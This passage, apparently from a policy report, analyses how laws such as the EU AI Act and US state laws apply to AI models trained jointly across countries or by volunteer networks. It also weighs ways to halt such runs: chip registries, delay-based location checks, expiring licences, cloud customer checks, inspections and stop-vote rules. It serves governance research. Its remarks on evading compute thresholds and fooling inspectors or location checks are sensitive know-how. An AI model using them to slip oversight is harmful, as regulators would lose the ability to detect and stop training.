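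Psyche, like Tornado Cash, uses smart contracts. If the organisers of a training network gave up the power to change its contract, they could no longer use it to pause a run. But training would still depend on participants supplying expensive chips for months, whereas a contract like Tornado Cash's costs almost nothing to keep available because the computers that maintain the blockchain run it along with everything else.

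Training also needs more human attention than Tornado Cash, which worked without its founders. Covenant AI's developers had to adjust their run twice when participation fell and progress slowed. Arresting the organisers partway through a run could leave a network unable to deal with such problems, even if nobody had the power to switch it off. Arresting them after training was over and other people had copies of the model would have little effect on it.

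## Whose law applies to a model trained in several countries

Suppose public computing centres in France, Canada and Japan train a language model together, with the French centre as coordinator. Each centre uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 2,300 H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Volunteers in forty countries then improve the model through reinforcement learning, together using another 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as the largest open runs so far. Finally, the French centre publishes the weights.

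Several authorities could act against this project, but each can give orders to only some of the people involved:

| Authority | What it can do | Whom this binds |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information, test the model, require safety measures or withdrawal from the EU market, impose fines | The model's provider |
| French, Canadian or Japanese government | Stop the machine in its own country | The operator of that machine |
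| California's attorney general | Ask a court for penalties | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Courts in a volunteer's country | Order that person to stop contributing, if local law gives them grounds | That volunteer |

The French government would have the most influence, because the coordinator is on its territory and it could order the French centre to end the joint training.

### Who owes the duties

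The EU's AI Act puts the duties on a model's provider. This is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not users pay. *Article 2* applies the Act to providers wherever they are based, so moving the coordinator from Paris to Montreal would not free it from the Act if it still offered the model in the EU.

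A joint model has several possible providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this in a single bullet point. When several organisations develop a model and a consortium places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. In the example, the French centre would probably be the provider. The Canadian and Japanese centres would have no direct obligations to the Commission, although they did two-thirds of the main training. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

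The French centre would be responsible for things it does not control. The provider of a highly capable model must protect it, and where appropriate the machines it runs on, from the start of the main training run. But the French centre cannot inspect a computer in Japan unless its partners agree. AI World describes research by Herbert Woisetschläger and colleagues on federated learning, in which participants keep their data and train a shared model. They found that the participants and the operator of the central server share legal responsibility, and that careless designs leave it unclear who is responsible for which part. The three centres would need to divide these responsibilities by contract before they began.

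If the French centre recruits the volunteers and publishes the result, their work is part of developing the same model. An independent network that modified the model could become a provider, but only if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The Commission's rough test is whether the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the compute used by the three centres is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the volunteers used less than a thirteenth of that. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute, so some of the most dangerous changes could fall below this threshold. The Commission could still argue that such a change had significantly increased the risk.

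### What the Act leaves out

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states and does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The three governments could therefore keep a private version for their armed forces, but the exclusion would not cover the version they published. The exclusion for models developed and used solely for scientific research would not apply either if anyone could download the model for any purpose. France might not avoid the Act even by keeping the model inside its civil service, because the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it affects people's rights, as a tax office's use might.

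The research centres might have a better argument that they are not doing business, since they are giving away a single model. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", but this can include models supplied free of charge, and the Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model is published. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet the Commission expects providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. In a joint run, the partners could know this before training starts, because they have to allocate the compute in advance. Requiring notice is a fairly small intrusion on development, and the Commission would find it easier to justify than a demand that the partners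 change how they train.

### Adding up the compute

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. None of the three centres alone uses that much compute, but together they use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When a developer averages or merges separately trained weights, as in DiLoCo, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them.

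The Commission also counts most of the volunteers' work. In reinforcement learning, this includes the compute used to generate attempts at problems, even those the developer discards. The Commission excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. A network that published all its attempts might therefore leave most of its compute out of the total. This would not matter in the example, because the three centres had already passed the threshold.

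| Rule | Threshold | The example: about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A model about five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Covered | Covered |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| California and New York: frontier model | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Covered |

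The duties still apply when the work is divided among three countries, but a breach is harder to detect. An inspector at any one site would see too little compute to pass the threshold, and the operator there might not know the total.

The French centre could ask the Commission to set aside the presumption of systemic risk. Such risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to change over time. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest in October 2026 used more than 100 times the compute of the example, so the centre would have a good case. It would still have to notify the Commission and carry out its duties while it waited for a decision. If it won, a suitable open licence would free it from most of the documentation, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

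### The American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

This wording could leave a gap for joint runs. Suppose the three centres trained a larger model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model, but no centre would have used enough compute by itself to be a frontier developer. A court might well attribute the whole run to a coordinator that directed it. Without a coordinator, each participant could argue that the law's duties fell on someone else.

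New York's definition of "person" closes much of this gap for private groups but not for governments. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert, but its definition appears to cover only nongovernmental bodies. A large volunteer network could therefore be a frontier developer, but three public centres probably could not. SB 53 does not define "person".

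The New York amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that it covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. On a literal reading, one volunteer in Buffalo might be enough to bring a model under the law. Unlike California's law, New York's exempts universities doing academic research.

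Even where SB 53 applies, it would do little to restrain an open network. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller frontier developer must publish a report on its model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so. The law also doesn't empower anyone to halt training.

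Both state laws may also be vulnerable to federal action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as possible prime targets for a challenge. President Trump's policy framework calls for federal law to override state laws on AI development.

### Duties tied to one site

Splitting a run matters much more when a legal duty depends on the size of a single site. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster in one data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. A company with 50,000 H100s at each of four separate sites would have had no cluster to report, despite owning 200,000 in total. The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which a company could not avoid by splitting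 the work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

As Ball objected, a developer can similarly evade a duty tied to one customer account by renting from several cloud companies. Lower thresholds help only if the authorities also collect the right information. The EU requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report on their energy use, and each site in the example would draw about three megawatts. A French site's report would show how much electricity it used, but not that it was training a model with partners in Canada and Japan.

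### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The model in the example is new, so it would get no such delay. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a research centre with almost no sales could be fined €15 million.

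The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which followed on 10 August, sets out in detail how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts to test them. The law firm CMS reports that the draft allowed the Commission to require access to source code, weights and the computers hosting a model. Some of the computers hosting a joint model could be in Canada or Japan, where the Commission cannot inspect them on its own authority.

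The strongest of these powers listed in the guidelines is recalling a model from the market, and an order to halt training is not listed. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can comply with a recall by closing access. The French centre could delete its own upload, but not the copies that others had downloaded. A public repository that hosts the file is not the provider, although national authorities might be able to use other laws to make it remove an unlawful model.

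### Companies, joint undertakings and treaty organisations

The founders could hand coordination to a new body, whose legal form would affect how easy it was to enforce an order against it. Enforcement would be simplest against a company. If the three governments set one up in France, the Commission could fine it, and French bailiffs could seize its assets if it did not pay. State ownership would not normally protect it. But if the company owned no chips, closing it would end the coordination and leave the three national machines with their hosts.

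Enforcement would be harder against a government acting in its own name. Member states' courts can enforce the Commission's fines against companies and public bodies with their own legal personality, but EU law exempts states. If the French state were the provider, the Commission might have to take it to the Court of Justice.

A joint undertaking, such as EuroHPC, is a body the EU creates to run a research programme. It can own supercomputers, sign contracts and appear in court. Under the EU's rules on privileges and immunities, nobody can seize its property without permission from the Court of Justice, so a French court could not impound a EuroHPC machine in France on its own authority. People can still bring claims against EuroHPC in the EU's courts.

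Enforcing the AI Act against EuroHPC would be awkward, because the Commission has sole charge of enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models and also sits on EuroHPC's governing board. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine EU bodies, in most cases up to €750,000, so it is unclear which of the two would act. Canada and Japan would probably also need a separate agreement with EuroHPC that could let them keep control of their own machines.

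A treaty organisation could be the hardest to regulate. CERN's member states gave it immunity from national courts, and the authorities may not enter its buildings without consent. The AI Act would still apply on paper to a similar organisation for AI, because Article 2 excludes international organisations only when they use AI systems for certain kinds of police and judicial cooperation. But a fine could go uncollected unless the organisation waived its immunity or its members made it pay.

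The founders of a joint project can limit its legal immunity in the treaty. ITER, a nuclear fusion project in France whose members include the EU, Japan and the United States, has immunity but must follow French law on nuclear safety. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin an irreversible stage of reactor assembly until the project had answered safety questions. The founders of a joint AI project could give a regulator similar power over training. France might have little choice but to require this, because EU law restricts member states' freedom to sign treaties that undercut common EU rules.

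### Orders that have to cross a border

Suppose the coordinator were a Montreal company that ignored a fine from the Commission. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission would have someone to contact, but the company's money would still be in Canada. Canadian courts, like those of most countries, generally refuse to collect another government's fines. The Commission could threaten to keep the company out of the EU market, but that would worry a firm with European customers much more than a group giving its model away.

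Canada and France have a treaty for helping each other with criminal investigations, as do Japan and the EU. Canada, France and Japan also belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets them ask one another to preserve and hand over electronic evidence. But these arrangements are mainly for crimes, and failing to file a safety report under the AI Act is a regulatory breach. The arrangements are also slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests, while the main training in the example would take 100 days.

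The Canadian and Japanese authorities would have few AI rules to enforce. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, and the AI law Japan passed later that year set no penalties. Both governments could still switch off machines they owned. In an emergency, an agreement among the three countries to stop training when one of them asked would probably be more useful than any of their AI laws.

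### Personal data and shared weights

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The Commission has recognised Canada and Japan as protecting it adequately, but the Canadian decision covers commercial organisations, and the Japanese one originally covered only the private sector. A public supercomputing centre might therefore need special contract terms or an agreement between the authorities. Japan recognised EU countries in return in 2019, but did not include Canada.

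The centres could avoid much of this by training on their own data and exchanging only weights. AI World cites a 2025 paper by Woisetschläger and colleagues, who argue that this is why federated learning fits the AI Act's data governance requirements. But a model can memorise parts of its training text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that anyone trying to extract the data from it is very unlikely to succeed.

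If the French centre could not show this, each update it sent to Canada might count as an export of personal data. Sending the model to volunteers in forty countries would be even harder to justify. The clarification that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend covers only data flows within the EU, so it would settle none of these cases.

### Volunteers who do not know one another

If the French centre withdrew and the volunteers carried on without it, each volunteer would answer mainly to the courts of their own country. In most places no law forbids lending a graphics card to a training run. A court would first have to find that someone had acted unlawfully, and then identify them. The network's records might contain only an internet address and a digital wallet. An internet provider can often match an address to a subscriber, but the authorities would need to ask separately in each country.

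Film companies faced this problem when they sued people who shared films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In *AF Holdings v. Does* (2014), an appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to let one company obtain the identities of 1,058 users in a single case. Most of them probably lived elsewhere, and downloading the same film at different times did not connect them closely enough to be sued together. Volunteers training a model are more closely connected, because the network may combine their updates in the same round. But many would never have communicated, and someone who joined for one evening could plausibly deny knowing what the others were doing.

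Courts can sometimes treat such a group as a single body. Ooki DAO ran a cryptocurrency trading platform governed by votes of its token holders, many of them anonymous. The US derivatives regulator sued the group itself and delivered the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 a federal court in California ruled that the group was an association that could be sued, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

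The Commission might try something similar, since the definition of a provider includes any "other body" that develops a model, and a collaborative can itself be the provider. A fine would be worth pursuing if the network had shared funds in Europe. An order to close its website might make recruitment harder. But neither would switch off a graphics card in a volunteer's home, and courts outside the EU would not have to enforce them.

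## How a run across many sites could still be stopped

A government that wants to halt a run spread over many sites has to find the chips, learn what they are computing and get enough of their owners to stop at about the same time. Members of a pooled run already know where one another's clusters are and what they are training, so only the last step is hard for them. All three steps are hard if the run uses an open network or its organisers hide it.

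Most of the tools that could help come from American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. They show where chips are and who rents them, which an authority would also need to know to stop a training run. Only chip licences that expire would let an authority stop a chip without its owner's cooperation, and nobody has yet built a working prototype of such a licence system.

| Safeguard | Readiness | Main cost | Chips already sold | Home computers |
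|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Needs engineering but no new research | Record-keeping by every owner and reseller | Yes, if owners declare them | Impractical |
| Location check | In early use | A few million dollars a year | Recent chips, if the owner installs software | No working system |
| Expiring licence | At least five years from wide use | Redesigned chips | No | Only future models, if makers add it |
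| Customer checks | Partly in force | Staff time and customers' privacy | Yes, if someone rents them out | No |
| Inspection | Possible now | Trained inspectors | Yes | Hardly |
| Whistleblower protection | Needs only legislation | Rewards and investigators | Yes | Yes, if a participant comes forward |

### Chip registries

A registry records the serial number, owner and location of each advanced chip from the factory until it is scrapped. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so the records could be complete at the start, but they would be harder to keep complete as chips are resold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips pass from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. An American registry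 could cover the first sale but would need help from foreign governments to follow later ones.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing the records with random return requests. The authority picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who has smuggled the chip to another country will probably miss the deadline. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so an occasional request would cause little disruption, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Germany seems unlikely to send chips from its JUPITER supercomputer to an American embassy at two days' notice, though it might accept the same test from an international body.

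A government can use a registry of major chip owners to identify whom to order to stop training. Some proposals would register only clusters above a certain size, but modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that registration by cluster size alone leaves a gap.

### Location checks based on signal delay

To check where a chip is, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built in at the factory and returns it, which shows that the reply came from that chip. The server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometres is at most

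*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2.

If the signal travels through fibre, a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 88 milliseconds to answer a server in Munich. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or on a busy network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several servers to estimate the chip's position. *GeoFINDR* (2025) applies this idea to rented cloud machines. It lists a median error of 166 kilometres for an older method and reports an average error of about 23 kilometres for its own. An error of 23 kilometres is usually small enough to identify the country.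 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more private version that could let a chip prove it is in a permitted area without revealing where.

Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could be working within about a year. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and says secure versions may need new chips. The timelines may differ because they assume different amounts of cheating. An owner who controls the network around a chip can interfere with the timing, and the check cannot find a chip that is switched off or still in a warehouse.

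The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 its trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that tracking was feasible. Foster is a sponsor of the tracking bill and had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are.

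TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, probably no more than a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works on Hopper and later chips, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove their identity cryptographically. The Hopper chips in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 could therefore give only weaker evidence.

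The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a legal duty for exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. But the version a House committee approved in March did not force chipmakers to add location tracking or a remote shutdown, and it let existing business practices count as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who is not a lawyer, quotes a passage that accepts "periodic" inspections as one option and objects that owners could prepare for them.

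Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is computing. For an open network, it would mainly help each government identify which participants are on its territory.

### Licences that expire

A chip with a time-limited licence slows down or shuts off unless an authority periodically renews its digital permit. Intel has used a similar principle to sell processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock.

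*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two designs. In the first, thousands of tiny circuits are spread across the chip, and each blocks an essential function once the chip has used up its permitted amount of computing. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In the second, a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal speed, so the last 50 days of a training run would take almost 14 years.

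The length of a chip's licence determines how fast a halt can take effect. If licences last 30 days and come up for renewal evenly over the month, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authority stopped renewing licences. Daily licences would make a halt much faster, but a failure at the authority could then shut down hospitals and banks within a day. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip.

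*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware. Replacing enough older chips would take another four years. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore not have a wide effect until some time between about 2032 and 2034.

### Customer checks across linked sites

Few developers own all the chips they use, so cloud companies are well placed to notice a large training run. They can verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Software can also recognise AI training from a job's use of power, memory and network links. In tests with cooperative users, the software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. It does worse when users split a job among several companies, and nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. Kryś and colleagues suggest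 looking at how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which internet addresses. This works best if cloud companies share their records, as Heim and Pilz suggest.

The United States took a large step towards such checks in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips, running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times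 as much as was used to train Covenant-72B.

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says these include sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a single unit. Sites that train one model with DiLoCo would probably qualify, so a restricted company could not avoid the limit by renting a little at each. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, which gives Nvidia a strong reason not to sell to it.

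This is the closest thing so far to a working rule for runs across many sites, but it applies only to customers from restricted countries. A French or Canadian developer could rent any amount of computing power without triggering it, and an open network may have no company behind it to check. The rule may also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover providing computing power, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act to obtain the authority it now claims.

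Wider checks would expose commercial secrets and personal information to more people. Customers who object could move to countries without such rules, and developers who own their machines have no cloud company to question them.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff time, and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the men replaced missing servers with replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines actually work. To stop a training run, inspectors would also need to see what the machines were running.

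Inspectors also have to know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991 partly because it concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. A pooled run on public supercomputers would be easy to inspect because their locations are known. Inspections would help with a hidden run mainly after a registry, a location check or an informant had identified a site.

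Spreading a run over many sites makes informants more likely, because each site needs technicians, electricians and managers. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and forbid employers from punishing them. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it then needed the House's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have up to 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report, so a 100-day training run could be more than half finished before an investigation began.

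The bill covers smuggling, so it would not protect someone who reported dangerous training on legally owned chips. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks at frontier developers, and the EU's whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. Staff on a secret government project might still break secrecy laws by speaking out. In an open network, participants can already see the training, so an informant would add little about it but could help identify the people running it.

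### Old chips and gaming cards

Chips already sold will remain a problem for licensing long after new ones have the necessary circuits. By Epoch AI's count, 1% of the computing power in the world's AI chips in late 2025 could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much computation as Grok 4's training took. These older chips will gradually fail or become too expensive to run, but until then governments would have to rely on registries, customer checks and inspections.

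Home computers are even harder to oversee. People buy gaming cards in shops without giving a reason, and checking how they use them would mean monitoring private homes. Leaving them out has mattered little so far, since Pluralis-8B, trained mostly on such cards, used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. If home networks became much more capable, authorities would have to focus on the organisers, the payment systems and the services that host the software.

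### Who would control the chips

The US government could probably give orders to whoever ran the licensing systems for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It could then cut off chips that foreigners had already bought, as it cut off their access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A pooled run that was safe from an export ban for months could stop as soon as its chips' permits expired.

Tracking gives the United States a weaker form of this power. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves. But the software collects data on how busy the chips are and how much they communicate, and sends it to an Nvidia service. If a coalition installed the software, this data might reveal that a training run had started. The requirement announced in November covers neoclouds but not public supercomputers,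 although some members might rent from neoclouds.

Nvidia can also pressure reluctant companies to join its tracking system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says cloud companies in the region must join to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

States could keep more of this power by running the systems themselves. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would give the government the start of its own registry. States could exchange totals from their national registries without any one state getting the full list.

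Control over expiring licences is harder to share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. Some researchers propose that a chip or a large training run should need digital signatures from several governments, or a majority of them. No prototype exists, and it is unclear what should happen if one government does not respond. If the United States kept sole control, other countries would have more reason to buy Chinese chips, which US licences would not cover.

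### A stop rule for five members

A coalition can give itself an off switch without special chips. Members can set out in their founding agreement who may halt the run, and the coordinator's software can stop merging updates once a halt is ordered. The main choice is how many members must agree to a halt.

Suppose any one of five members can halt the run, and each independently would do so in 80% of true emergencies and 5% of false alarms. All five would miss an emergency only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), so the run would stop in 99.97% of emergencies. But it would also stop in 23% of false alarms, because the chance that no member halts it is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

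| Votes needed | Emergencies halted | False alarms halted | Emergencies halted if votes are partly linked | False alarms halted if votes are partly linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 23% | 90% | 14% |
| Two | 99.3% | 2.3% | 90% | 4% |
| Three | 94% | 0.1% | 87% | 3% |
| Five | 33% | Almost none | 56% | 2.5% |

If members vote independently, requiring two votes to halt the run is an attractive compromise. It would stop nearly as many emergencies as letting any one member halt it, with about a tenth as many needless halts. Requiring unanimity would be much worse, because the run would continue through two-thirds of emergencies.

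Real votes would not be independent. The members would probably all rely on the coordinator's monitoring, and if it missed a problem, they would all miss it. They might also all be reluctant to stop a project they had paid for. The last two columns of the table assume that in half of all cases the five members follow one shared report, which is right as often as a single member would be. The run then continues through at least a tenth of emergencies under every rule. More votes cannot correct an error that everyone shares, so the coalition would gain more from a second team of evaluators with its own tests and direct access to the model.

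The rule for halting a run may also change how members vote. If any member can halt it alone, a government might threaten to do so unless it gets more computing time. If three must agree, each may wait for another to go first.

A coalition could reduce these problems by setting different rules for a short pause and a longer halt. Any member, or the engineer on duty, could pause the run for three days, and it would restart only if three members agreed. Ten false alarms would then cause about two needless pauses and delay the run by about a week, if members voted promptly to restart. An emergency pause should not wait for ministers to meet. Even OpenAI, which did not have to consult anyone else, took hours to stop its run in September 2026.

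The agreement also has to specify how to treat a government's failure to reply. Suppose training continues each week only if all five governments sign a renewal, and each fails to reply in 2% of weeks. Training would then halt by accident about one week in ten. If three signatures were enough, accidental halts would almost disappear, but stopping the run on purpose would take three refusals.

### Checkpoints and published weights

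A stop rule also has to forbid members from training their own copies alone, and to cover every checkpoint. The members could encrypt stored checkpoints and divide the key so that at least three members would have to work together to open the files. This protects copies on disk, but a chip needs the weights unencrypted while it is training, and the host could copy them then. Some Nvidia chips can shield data even from the machine's owner, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that this did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips.

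Publishing a model needs a stricter rule than training it, because the members cannot undo publication. They could require all five members to approve a release. If each wrongly approved a dangerous model 20% of the time, and they judged independently, all five would approve it in 0.03% of cases. The same rule should apply to checkpoints saved during training. A member that left the coalition would have to delete its copies, but no inspector could prove that it had kept none. The founders therefore have to decide before training starts which members they trust with a full copy.
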